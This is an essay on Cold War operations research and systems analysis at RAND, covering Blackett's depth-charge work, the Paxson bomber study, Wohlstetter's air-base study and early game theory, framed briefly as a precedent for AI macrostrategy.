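# Cold War systems analysis and nuclear strategy as precedents for AI strategy

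## From wartime operations research to McNamara's Pentagon

Systems analysis is a way of comparing whole future weapons systems or policies by their costs and effects. Analysts developed it in the late 1940s and the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by the Air Force. Several of these analysts took it to the Pentagon in 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense. Systems analysis and related methods influenced which bombers and missiles the United States bought, how its officials thought about nuclear war and, later, how they tried to tell whether they were winning in Vietnam.

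Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the wartime use of mathematics and data to improve military operations already under way. The two share most of their techniques, but analysts discover their mistakes sooner in operations research.

### Depth charges and convoys

British scientists who helped the Royal Air Force use its new radar called their work "operational research", according to AUSA's *Operations Research and the United States Army* (2015). In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett set up an operational research section at Coastal Command, the air force branch that hunted German submarines. Lancaster University lists its members as three physicists, three communications experts, four mathematicians and several physiologists and biologists.

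Their best-known result concerned the depth charge, a bomb that explodes at a chosen depth under water. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* explains the reasoning. Coastal Command assumed that a U-boat would sight an aircraft about two minutes before the attack and could dive a hundred feet in that time, so crews set their charges for a hundred feet. They damaged very few submarines. Blackett's group studied the combat data and found that the assumption was correct on average but misleading, because once a U-boat had reached a hundred feet the pilot could no longer see where to aim. The boats he could still hit were the ones he had surprised, at twenty-five feet or less, and a charge exploding far below them did little harm. Walton, in a study of Coastal Command's analysts, puts the lethal radius of the 250-pound charge at only 15 to 20 feet. Blackett's group recommended a setting of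 twenty-five feet.

Accounts differ on how quickly the new depth setting improved results. American Heritage says the results were so good that captured U-boat crews believed the British had a powerful new explosive. HistoryNet, describing an American change from 75 feet to 25, reports an immediate fivefold gain. Walton describes a long argument with the Air Staff and a gradual change of settings, with the lethality of each attack on a visible U-boat rising from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. The depth setting doesn't explain the whole rise, because the British also adopted a new explosive, Torpex, which Baxter says played an important part. But crews kept flying, attacking and reporting, so a bad recommendation would probably have shown up in the reports of the following weeks.

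The work on convoys was similar. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains that the number of ships lost per attack hardly changed with the size of the convoy. At first this seemed to mean that large convoys gave no protection, but the analysts then realized that they should look at the share of ships lost. If an attack sinks three ships whatever the size of the convoy, a convoy of thirty loses a tenth of its ships and a convoy of sixty loses a twentieth. Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would want his own children to sail in. The Naval Submarine League records that losses fell dramatically once the authorities took his advice.

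*Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND text excerpted on the blog Isegoria, offers an explanation for why civilians with no naval training did so well. Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old, and an admiral of his day could spend a lifetime learning to fight with such ships, so a physicist could not have taught him much. In the Second World War, the equipment was so new that officers had little experience to set against a calculation. By that reasoning, nuclear war seemed an even better field for analysts because nobody had any experience of it, though they would also have no combat reports to work from.

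### RAND and the hope for a science of war

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, feared that his scientists would return to universities and industry once the war ended. In the autumn of 1945 he had $30 million left in his research budget, and he pledged $10 million to a group of civilian researchers that the Douglas Aircraft Company would house. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) reports that by March 1946 Project RAND (short for "research and development") was at work as a separate division of Douglas. Its task was to recommend "preferred" methods and instruments of air warfare. In a talk of about 1955, RAND explained that it used "preferred" as economists do. Once someone had specified the job, the preferred option was the one that did it at the lowest cost or did the most for a given budget.

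The arrangement with Douglas soon became awkward, because researchers on the company's premises were advising the Air Force about aircraft while Douglas wanted to sell it aircraft. Douglas's managers came to think the connection was hurting their chances of winning contracts. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan that the foundation guaranteed gave RAND $1 million in operating capital. The Air Force remained by far its largest customer. RAND grew from 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million in 1948 to 1,100 employees and over $20 million in 1962 (Watts 2017, *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*). By then the Air Force needed RAND too. When the Air Force, under pressure from Congress, tried that year to tighten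 its control over RAND, RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, answered that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to close it, and the Air Force gave way.

Some of the people involved at the start wanted to go well beyond advice on aircraft and build a science of warfare. The mathematician Warren Weaver had directed the Applied Mathematics Panel, which worked late in the war on a general theory of "military worth". He thought of worth roughly as a firm thinks of profit, as the largest excess of return over cost. In January 1946 he wrote a classified essay on a mathematically based science of warfare. He declined an offer to direct RAND and recommended a colleague from the panel, John Williams, who later led its mathematicians. In a 1947 memorandum quoted by Hounshell, Williams wrote that scientific method had succeeded in the war with small, isolated parts of the theory of warfare, and that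 these successes "suggest the possibility of similarly treating the entire subject".

That was a long step from the wartime work, in which analysts had succeeded with problems where they could hold nearly everything fixed and watch what happened. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician and RAND consultant, saw the difficulty before Williams wrote. At a meeting in December 1946, he argued for staying close to hard data on the physical effects of weapons, the numbers available and the effectiveness of countermeasures. He held that the further an analysis moved from these data, the less reliable its results became. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and logician on RAND's staff, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty and wanted to include human behaviour. The group settled on a position closer to Helmer's.

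His side of the argument brought in new people. After a conference in New York in September 1947, RAND set up an economics department under Charles Hitch and a social science department under Hans Speier. The departments outlasted the general theory. RAND's first two large systems analyses, of strategic bombing and air defence, both disappointed, and in the early 1950s its researchers turned to narrower problems, work that made RAND's name.

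### Weapons for a war that nobody had fought

In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955), one of the method's leading practitioners, explained what had changed since the war. He began with a wartime analyst choosing a formation for B-17s on their way to bomb targets deep in Germany. The number of aircraft was fixed, as were the bombs, the targets and the German defences. The obvious goal was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. The analyst had two, four or at most sixteen cases to work out.

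A planner choosing forces for ten or fifteen years ahead has none of these fixed points. Hitch counted ten variables in a much simplified bomber problem, among them speed, range, altitude, bases and enemy defences. If each can take two values, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations to compare, and with four values each there are 4<sup>10</sup>, more than a million. Faster computers only partly solve this, because people must still find the data for every case. So the analyst has to choose what to keep and what to drop, "for the most part by sheer judgment". Hitch thought that most failed analyses went wrong at this step.

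Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. If a plan rests on ten independent guesses, such as whether allies will lend their airfields and whether enemy fighters will be effective at 60,000 feet, and each guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. A force designed only for that future will almost certainly face a different one. Statistical refinement does not help much. Hitch called elaborate treatment of chance fluctuations "an expensive frill" in long-range problems, where the central values are themselves unknown.

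Then there is the enemy, who reacts, and who in 1955 probably did not know himself what he would do in 1960. And there is the criterion problem, the difficulty of choosing the measure by which one option counts as better than another. The best air force for a thermonuclear war is a poor one for a small war on the edge of Asia. Hitch warned that a bad criterion could easily produce the best possible system for the wrong war at the wrong time. (He added, fairly, that one can make the same mistake without any analysis.)

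He still thought the work worth doing, and he had successful cases to cite. One concerned interceptors, the fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers. Air Force doctrine gave each a 50 per cent chance of killing a bomber it intercepted, which looked excellent by the standards of the last war. RAND's analysts pointed out that the next attack might be a single massive atomic raid, and that getting an interceptor into position cost so much that its armament hardly affected the total. More armament would raise the chance of a kill by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent. The argument relied on engineering, cost accounting and one assumption about Soviet plans, and it persuaded the Air Force to change its doctrine.

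When the future was truly uncertain, Hitch advised analysts to hedge. If a bomber force would work well from overseas bases but badly without them, the analyst should look for a design that does tolerably in both cases, such as a bomber that normally uses the bases but can fly from the United States with aerial refueling. If there is no such design, the analyst should estimate the cost of insuring against losing the bases and leave the decision to the commanders.

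Hitch's general defence of analysis was that the difficulties lie in the problems themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress face the same unknowns, and no one is expert in the whole field, so no one's unaided intuition deserves much trust either. This is a good argument against giving up analysis, but a weaker one for believing any particular answer. Hitch acknowledged that, judged by results, the case for analysis of broad problems was "comparatively unproved". He used election nights to illustrate the rivalry between models and experts. In 1952 the UNIVAC computer called the result correctly from early returns while the experts refused to believe it, but in 1954 it was badly wrong. Everyone knew within a day or so whether the computer had been right, whereas an analysis of the bomber force of 1965 would get no such test unless there was a war.

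RAND discussed these doubts openly. The lectures from its courses for officers, which Quade (1964) collected in *Analysis for Military Decisions*, set out to show the weaknesses and possible abuses of the approach as well as its uses. *Defense Decisions* (1961), a RAND paper from the year the analysts went to Washington, conceded that operations research had "a spotty record" in aiding complex decisions on national defence.

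### Program budgeting

McNamara was president of the Ford Motor Company before he came to the Pentagon. He made Hitch his comptroller, the official in charge of the defence budget, and hired several other people from RAND. One of them, the economist Alain Enthoven, ran the systems analysis office and in 1965 became an assistant secretary of defense. Hitch and his RAND colleague Roland McKean had published a textbook, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, in 1960, and Hounshell describes it as the operating manual of the "McNamara revolution".

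Their main administrative tool was program budgeting. Until then each service had drawn up its own budget, a year at a time, under headings such as personnel and procurement. These budgets showed what the Air Force paid its people, but not what the country spent on its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The new system grouped spending by purpose and projected forces and costs several years ahead. It put the Navy's Polaris submarines under the same heading as the Air Force's bombers and Minuteman missiles, so analysts could ask which of them would add most for the next billion dollars. To answer, they needed a measure of how well the forces served their purpose, so the criterion problem discussed in RAND's seminars became part of preparing the annual budget.

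By the end of the 1960s the analysts had lost some of their standing, which the Dupuy Institute attributes to the Vietnam War, criticism in Congress and the military services' unhappiness with the work. In the early 1970s critics including RAND's Martin Shubik pointed out that the relationships in the Army's combat simulations were not based on real-world data.

### Deterrence in a simple example

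Much of the analysts' nuclear work used four terms. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect unacceptable losses. A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is the retaliation that the victim's surviving forces can deliver. Counterforce means attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

Suppose two countries, A and B, have a hundred missiles each, and each missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. B keeps its missiles far apart. If A launches a counterforce first strike with all its missiles, about twenty of B's should survive, and B can fire them at twenty of A's cities. If A's leaders expect that and find it unacceptable, they do not attack.

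If B instead keeps its hundred missiles on five bases, twenty to a base, A needs to fire only two missiles at each base, ten in all. Each base has a 4 per cent chance of escaping both, so the chance that all five are destroyed is 0.96<sup>5</sup>, about 82 per cent. A would still have ninety missiles. B has as many weapons as before but has lost most of its power to deter. If both countries are this exposed, each also has a reason to shoot first in a crisis. RAND's study of air bases made a similar point about real bombers.

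The arithmetic takes a minute, but nobody could observe the inputs, which included the reliability of missiles that no one had fired in a war and the losses that a foreign government would consider unacceptable.

### Timeline, 1946 to 1975

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Project RAND begins work inside Douglas Aircraft |
| 1948 | RAND becomes an independent non-profit corporation |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
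| 1950 | RAND completes its first large systems analysis, on strategic bombing |
| 1955 | Hitch publishes his appraisal of systems analysis |
| 1961 | McNamara takes office and appoints Hitch; SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan for nuclear war, comes into force |
| 1965 | American ground combat troops arrive in Vietnam; President Johnson extends program budgeting to civilian agencies |
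| 1968 | McNamara leaves the Pentagon |
| 1975 | The Vietnam War ends with the fall of Saigon |

AI macrostrategy is the study of how advanced AI may change the world's long-run course and which large-scale choices would make the outcome better. People who work on it compare policies for systems that do not exist yet, often using probabilities and game models that cannot be checked against past events. Hitch would have recognised this problem, which RAND's analysts faced for decades. Enough of their work is now public to show how accurate some of their numbers were.

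## Choosing what to maximise: RAND's bomber study and air-base study

In March 1950 RAND finished its first large systems analysis, a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, and recommended that the Air Force buy cheap propeller aircraft. The Air Force rejected the advice. Four years later a smaller RAND team published a study of where the Air Force should base its bombers, and the Air Force made its main recommendation official policy. The second team used much simpler mathematics, but it thought harder about what to measure and tested its recommendation against more than one possible war.

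### Paxson's bomber study

Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force in England, took charge of the bomber study in 1947. He shared the hope for a mathematical science of war and tried to put every part of an atomic attack into equations. According to Watts, the work kept growing. Relating a bomber's shape, size, weight, engines and performance took well over a hundred equations. Paxson also calculated the results of duels between bombers and interceptors, and his kill rates were far above those of the Second World War. In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have, and Collbohm used the request to make the team finish.

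Paxson then narrowed the problem to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in the first strike. He assumed a fixed amount of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) and a fixed sum of money to buy a force and run it for four years. Even so, the final report, R-173, covered more than 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

The team ranked the bombers by damage done for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost and damage per crew lost. A turboprop (a propeller aircraft with turbine engines) weighing about 107,000 pounds ranked first on the first two measures. The third favoured a bomber of about 170,000 pounds, more than half as heavy again, and the team could not determine from the equations which measure was right.

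Some of the inputs were also much rougher than these weights suggest. American planners' newest target data were German aerial photographs from 1942 and 1943, and crews could not be sure of finding Soviet cities, especially at night or in bad weather. This is an early case of spurious precision, stating a result more exactly than its inputs justify.

### One strike, one budget, one kind of bomb

Paxson's team counted losses in two of its ratios but gave no credit for the damage a surviving bomber could do on later missions. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the same money buys 100 turboprops or 50 jets. On each mission, 60 per cent of the turboprops hit a target and 50 per cent come home. For the jets, both figures are 90 per cent.

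| Strikes flown | Targets hit by turboprops | Targets hit by jets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | about 86 |
| 3 | 105 | about 122 |

The turboprop is the better buy if the war consists of one strike, but the jet is better if there are three. Staff at the Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education, made this objection in 1950 in a critique that General George Kenney had ordered. They thought a more realistic study, with several strikes, would probably favour the jet. They also argued that the turboprop's advantage depended on a small budget and that jets would be more efficient with a larger one.

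Paxson's small budget was a reasonable guess at the time. President Truman had proposed holding defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950, and some of the officers planning future purchases liked RAND's attention to economy. But North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, three months after RAND finished the report, and the Defense Department's budget authority rose to more than $47 billion for fiscal 1951 and more than $60 billion for 1952. Paxson can't fairly be blamed for not predicting the war, but he could have repeated the comparison at two or three times the budget to see whether the turboprop still won.

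The team also assumed that as late as 1960 the United States would have only fission bombs, with yields equal to thousands of tons of TNT. Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would pursue the hydrogen bomb, probably too late for the team to change its calculations. The first production model entered service in 1955, and hydrogen bombs could have yields of millions of tons. One aircraft carrying such a bomb could do as much damage as many carrying fission bombs, so there was less reason to buy large numbers of cheap aircraft and more reason to pay for ones that would reach their targets. Lewis (1981), in *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough*, argues that these weapons seemed to solve the technical problems of atomic bombing, while its goals remained disconnected from the country's traditional military aims.

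Paxson's team had considered only one such goal, an all-out attack on Soviet industry. It left out attacks on Soviet nuclear forces and a limited strike meant to make Moscow halt an offensive in Europe. Air forces also keep bombers long enough for their purpose to change. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the air-base study, gave the B-36 as an example in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a lecture from a RAND course. American planners conceived it in 1941 to bomb Germany from across the Atlantic if Britain fell. Later they wanted it in case the island campaign against Japan failed, and then as insurance against trouble with the B-29. After the war, its purpose became atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

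The Air Force had meanwhile settled on the design of the B-52, a long-range jet, in October 1948. Watts counts 76 still in the active inventory and thinks this long service goes far to vindicate the officers who rejected R-173. His argument relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in 1950 was choosing a bomber for the next century. The Air University's critique is better evidence that the officers were right, because its staff found the weak assumptions within months, without knowing how the jets would turn out.

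Hounshell calls the study a debacle. He also faults it for ignoring how little fissile material the country had, but this seems to conflict with Paxson's statement of the problem, which holds the amount of fissile material fixed. Despite the study's failure, the Air Force took to systems analysis. It was competing with the Navy for money and the atomic mission, and many airmen saw that an appearance of scientific rigour would help.

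### The criterion problem

In January 1951 six RAND economists, among them Hitch and Andrew Marshall, wrote *What Is the Best System?* (D-860). Watts, who quotes it at length, knows of no earlier statement of the criterion problem.

Ideally, the economists argued, an analyst would choose the system that leaves the country best off after subtracting everything the country gives up to have it. Identifying that system would require a "social utility function", a formula that puts destroyed targets, dollars, lives and political consequences on a single scale. The economists wrote that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one. An analyst therefore has to use partial measures of success, such as Soviet targets destroyed, and of cost, such as dollars. Dollar figures omit the lives of the crews and usually the value of the aircraft that return. Choosing the measure of success takes judgment,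 because a nation's political aims in a war are seldom numerical.

They objected in particular to ratios of one physical output to one physical input. Returns diminish, so doubling a single input will not keep doubling the damage. A bomber force also uses several scarce resources, and a planner who economises only on the weight of aircraft lost will waste some of the others.

McKean later gave a simple example of a common error in the 1964 volume that Quade edited. One bombing system, already on hand, would destroy 10 targets and cost $1 billion. Another would destroy 200 targets and cost $50 billion. The first has the better ratio, destroying 10 targets per billion dollars against the second's 4. But if only a force that could destroy 150 targets would deter the Soviet Union, the first system is useless and, as McKean remarked, might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

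The ratio is probably a poor guide, because diminishing returns make it unlikely that the Air Force could buy twenty copies of the small system and destroy 200 targets for $20 billion. The difference between the two systems is more informative. The large one destroys 190 more targets for $49 billion more, or about $258 million for each extra target, compared with $100 million for each of the first ten. Whether the extra targets are worth that much depends on what the force is for.

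One way to avoid this problem is to fix either the budget or the job. Paxson fixed the budget when he measured damage for a fixed cost, but the result then depended on the budget he chose. His other two measures, damage per pound lost and damage per crew lost, fixed neither, so a force can score very well on them by losing almost nothing and destroying very little.

RAND made one more attempt at a very broad analysis, Edward Barlow's Air Defense Study, which began before Paxson's team had finished. Its first design called for 54 component analyses, which Barlow's team later cut to seven. (In 1948 another RAND group had studied air defence without proposing a system, because it held that the choice depended on the wider state of international relations.) After Barlow's study ended in 1951, RAND's managers decided to concentrate on key component problems where the payoff might be large. An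 internal document that Hounshell quotes adds that "no further broad systems analysis in this field should be contemplated".

### Wohlstetter's air bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for a study of overseas bases. Congress had authorised $1.5 billion for fiscal year 1952 alone to build them for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers. Wohlstetter, then a consultant, nearly turned the job down because it looked mechanical. He changed his mind when he realised that Soviet bombers would increasingly threaten such bases, and that the Air Force therefore needed to reconsider how it based and operated the whole force. RAND's managers were reluctant to form another large team, so he persuaded an engineer, Robert Lutz, and two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, to work with him.

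The Air Force's plan for 1956 relied mainly on about 1,600 B-47s, medium jet bombers with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles. In peacetime most would sit on thirty bases in the United States, 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet targets. When war began, nearly all would move overseas and fight from there.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways of using the same bombers. They could operate from advanced overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, from intermediate overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refueling in the air, or from the United States with brief landings at overseas bases to refuel. The team traced the differences in cost and losses to four distances.

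| Distance from the base to | What the team calculated |
|---|---|
| The targets | Refueling B-47s in the air to reach 3,600, 4,200 and 5,200 nautical miles cost three, five and ten times as much as operating them at 1,750 |
| Good entry points into Soviet defences | Bases around the Soviet Union let bombers approach from the south in darkness and forced Soviet fighters to spread out |
| The source of supplies | Operating from overseas raised a wing's peacetime cost by more than half, though the exact distance made little difference |
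| Soviet airfields | Bombers near the Soviet Union were easier to destroy on the ground, and moving back to intermediate bases helped little against atomic attack |

Refueling on the ground near Soviet territory kept most of the advantages of being close. Adding a refueling base raised the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s by only about 15 per cent. A bomber would spend two or three hours at the base, so few aircraft would probably be there during an attack. In a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refueled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refueled one.

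Marshall told Watts decades later that SAC's survival had emerged as Wohlstetter's main criterion during the work. The force had to keep enough bombers after a surprise atomic attack to deliver a second strike, an argument Wohlstetter later made to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror". The choice of criterion can reverse a conclusion. For example, the team calculated that better radar, shelters, dispersal and interceptors at the overseas bases would add 30 per cent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. Both figures can hold only if the measures doubled the share of bombers surviving, since 1.30 divided by 0.65 is 2.

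The team admitted it had "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956", so it varied them. If the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs and 200 bombers against SAC, fighting from advanced overseas bases cost less than refueling in the air but more than refueling on the ground. With 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the cost of the advanced system rose to that of the air-refueled one, while the cost of the ground-refueled system changed relatively little. The intermediate bases were the worst option because they were expensive even under the lighter attack and vulnerable to the heavier one.

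Wohlstetter and colleagues explained that the Soviet Union could answer shelters with bigger bombs and extra bases with more bombs, but neither response would help much if the aircraft had already left. For the same reason, the team wanted better radar warning and faster evacuation for the bases in the United States. It estimated that, without adequate warning, an attack with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, the attack would destroy less than 20 per cent.

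The team also compared how much each system would cost to destroy the same targets, and then how many targets each could destroy on the same budget. Refueling on the ground did better in both comparisons, and by a wider margin when the budget was fixed.

### Why simpler mathematics was enough

The air-base team wanted a system that would do tolerably well in very different wars, as Hitch advised, rather than an exact optimum. The gaps between the systems were large enough to remain despite a good deal of error in the estimates. A 20 per cent error in the price of a tanker, for example, matters little when one system costs three times as much as another.

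The team also left out some costs that would have made the losing systems look worse, such as bombers lost through repeated refueling in the air. It also addressed a common argument for close bases, that bombers could fly more often from them. RAND's *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* quotes General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, telling the Senate that a bomber needing two or three refuelings in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. Wohlstetter's team assumed that bombers at overseas bases flew missions twice as often as bombers at home, and found that the ground-refueled force still destroyed targets faster for the same money, partly because it lost fewer aircraft on the ground. This only partly answers Vandenberg, whose figures imply a difference of at least five to one, though he was comparing close bases with refueling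 in the air.

In his 1958 lecture, Wohlstetter compared skill in building models to good handwriting, which helps a novelist but does not produce a novel. He thought the harder work was asking useful questions and devising good alternatives. This is a fair account of his own study, but his problem was also easier than Paxson's, because he took the bombers as given and looked only a few years ahead, while Paxson tried to choose both the bombs and the aircraft.

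### Doubts about the success

Quade, a RAND colleague, made the air-base study a teaching example and credited it with saving the Air Force a billion dollars in planned construction. It is hard to tell how much of the change in basing was RAND's doing. By the time R-266 appeared, the Air Force was already moving some B-47 wings towards the system the report recommended, and it had planned for some time to operate its heavy bombers from home with stops overseas. But the team gave some 92 briefings during the work, and RAND dates the end of the first phase to 1953, so its advice may have contributed to the shift. Hounshell thinks the study's fame has distorted the history of RAND, and he compares this to describing an elephant from its tail.

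The team expected the main Soviet long-range bomber in 1956 to be the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. The team's assumption that the Tu-4 could reach bases in the United States on a one-way flight looks doubtful. Watts, drawing on the historian Steven Zaloga, writes that it could not reach even the north-eastern United States one-way from the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of the Soviet Union. If so, the team exaggerated the danger the Tu-4 posed to those bases, although Soviet bombers with longer range began to enter service in the mid-1950s. The error would matter less to the case against the overseas bases, because a third of the operating bases were within reach of light bombers.

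Some officers valued overseas bases for reasons that a count of surviving bombers leaves out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* reports Major General Dale Smith's view of overseas missile bases. He argued that an attacker who destroyed the bases first would give the United States extra warning, and that one who did not would have to time missiles to land overseas and in the United States at once.

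The recommended system also depended on warning. The team had tested it against four times as many bombs, but mainly ones carried by aircraft that radar could detect. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defences proposed for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, and that the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade. The bombers at home needed more protection even before then. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 further measures to give them more warning, help more of them escape and speed SAC's recovery after an attack.

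## Game theory at RAND: what it promised and what it delivered

Wohlstetter's team allowed for the enemy's reaction by checking which basing system survived several hypothetical Soviet attacks. Some of RAND's mathematicians hoped to calculate the reaction instead, using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Hounshell lists game theory among the methods RAND developed because the wartime techniques could not handle systems that change while the analyst studies them.

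The mathematician John von Neumann published a founding paper on game theory in 1928 and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a large book in 1944. John Williams persuaded von Neumann to become a part-time RAND consultant in December 1947. American Heritage reports that Williams was captivated by the theory but saw a serious limitation in it, because an analyst needs numbers for the probabilities and for what each side values, and mathematicians had no way to supply them. This was one reason he wanted economists and social scientists at RAND.

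### Zero-sum games

A zero-sum game is a conflict in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose a bomber can fly high or low, and a fighter must choose, before seeing the bomber, whether to wait high or low. These invented figures give the chance that the fighter shoots the bomber down.

| | Fighter waits high | Fighter waits low |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber flies high | 80% | 20% |
| Bomber flies low | 20% | 60% |

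If bombers always fly low, the fighters will learn to wait low and will shoot down 60 per cent. If bombers always fly high, the fighters will wait high and shoot down 80 per cent. Fighters waiting at the wrong height shoot down only 20 per cent, so the bombers do better by choosing their height at random and flying high 40 per cent of the time. Their risk is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 against a high fighter and 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 against a low one, both of which equal 44 per cent. The fighters can guarantee themselves the same 44 per cent by waiting high 40 per cent of the time, so neither side can do better against a competent opponent.

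Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution of this kind. Mathematicians call it the minimax solution because each player minimizes his maximum possible loss. The approach is cautious, since a crew that knew the fighter was waiting high could cut its risk to 20 per cent by flying low, and following the minimax rule means giving up that chance in return for the guarantee.

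Air combat suited this mathematics well because the two crews want opposite things, have only a few tactics, and meet often enough for average results to be meaningful. *Applications of Game Theory in Fighter Versus Bomber Combat* (1955) adds that either side can change its tactics fairly easily, so an analyst comparing future weapons should not assume that the enemy will keep using the old ones. Searches have the same structure, as when a submarine chooses a route and an aircraft chooses where to look.

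Duels add the question of when to shoot. In *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, Bellman and Blackwell (1949) studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently. A simpler duel shows the reasoning. Each side has one shot, each knows when the other has fired, and both become more accurate as they get closer. A pilot who fires now wins with a probability equal to his own accuracy, because if he misses, the bomber's gunner can wait for a certain hit. If the pilot holds his fire and the gunner shoots, the pilot wins whenever the gunner misses. So the pilot should fire as soon as his accuracy equals the gunner's chance of missing, for example at the range where he has a 70 per cent chance of a hit and the gunner has 30 per cent.

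### Paxson and Quade's duel

Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade applied this kind of reasoning in the bomber study. Watts, citing the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, reports that their model gave an interceptor in a certain position relative to the bomber a 60 per cent chance of killing it, whereas interceptors in roughly the same position had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time in the Second World War.

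An error of that size would ruin any calculation that depended on it. A bomber facing three such attacks has a 6 per cent chance of surviving on the model's figure (0.4<sup>3</sup>) and a 94 per cent chance on the wartime one (0.98<sup>3</sup>). Some of the gap may have been legitimate, since Paxson was planning for future aircraft with better weapons, but only the 2 per cent figure came from combat. Game theory can identify the best moment to fire, given the accuracy of the guns, but not how often a frightened pilot in poor visibility will find that moment. The model could not separate the effect of new weapons from the effect of assuming faultless crews.

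### The prisoner's dilemma

Nuclear strategy raised a further difficulty, because a war that destroys both countries is not zero-sum. The mathematician John Nash had recently proposed a way to solve games in which the players share some interests. He looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. In January 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game whose only equilibrium is bad for both players, to see whether real people would reach it.

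The game later acquired a story about two prisoners in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, he goes free instead of serving one year, and if the other confesses, he serves five years instead of ten. Both therefore confess and serve five years each, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

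Flood and Dresher's players were Williams and the RAND economist Armen Alchian. The table gives their payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first. Cooperating corresponds to staying silent, and defecting to confessing.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each man could earn more in any single round by defecting. At the equilibrium, with both defecting in all 100 rounds, Alchian would have won nothing and Williams 50 cents. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, including 60 rounds in which both did. Alchian won 40 cents and Williams 65, more than at the equilibrium but less than the 50 cents and one dollar they would have won by both cooperating in every round.

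Nash objected that the experiment did not test his idea. The same two men had played each other a hundred times, so they were playing one long game in which each could punish or reward the other's earlier moves. In a long game with no known end, cooperation backed by the threat of punishment can be an equilibrium. Nash was still surprised at how inefficiently the two had collected their money.

### Von Neumann's case for striking first

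His objection matters for nuclear war because the players might get only one round. Field (2014) explains in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* that von Neumann thought the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. He reasoned that each country would be better off striking first whatever the other did, so the United States should attack at once. If others proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he remarked, "I say why not today?" Shortly before his death in 1957, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam that he was certain a nuclear war would happen and kill everyone.

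He was not alone in wanting to attack. Williams argued forcefully for preventive war, though he had readily cooperated with Alchian. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately provoking a war with the Soviet Union in the near future, and President Eisenhower refused. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Soviet forces were very weak, the White House aide Carl Kaysen worked out a plan for a first strike, which the government also rejected.

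Whether the confrontation was a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose the attacker's payoff is 10 if a first strike disarms the victim, −100 if the victim retaliates, and 0 if there is peace. If the victim is not planning to attack, striking first is better than peace only when the chance of escaping retaliation is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. If the payoff from a strike that draws retaliation is −20 instead, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. Below the threshold, each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. The game then has a second equilibrium in which nobody attacks, and von Neumann's argument fails.

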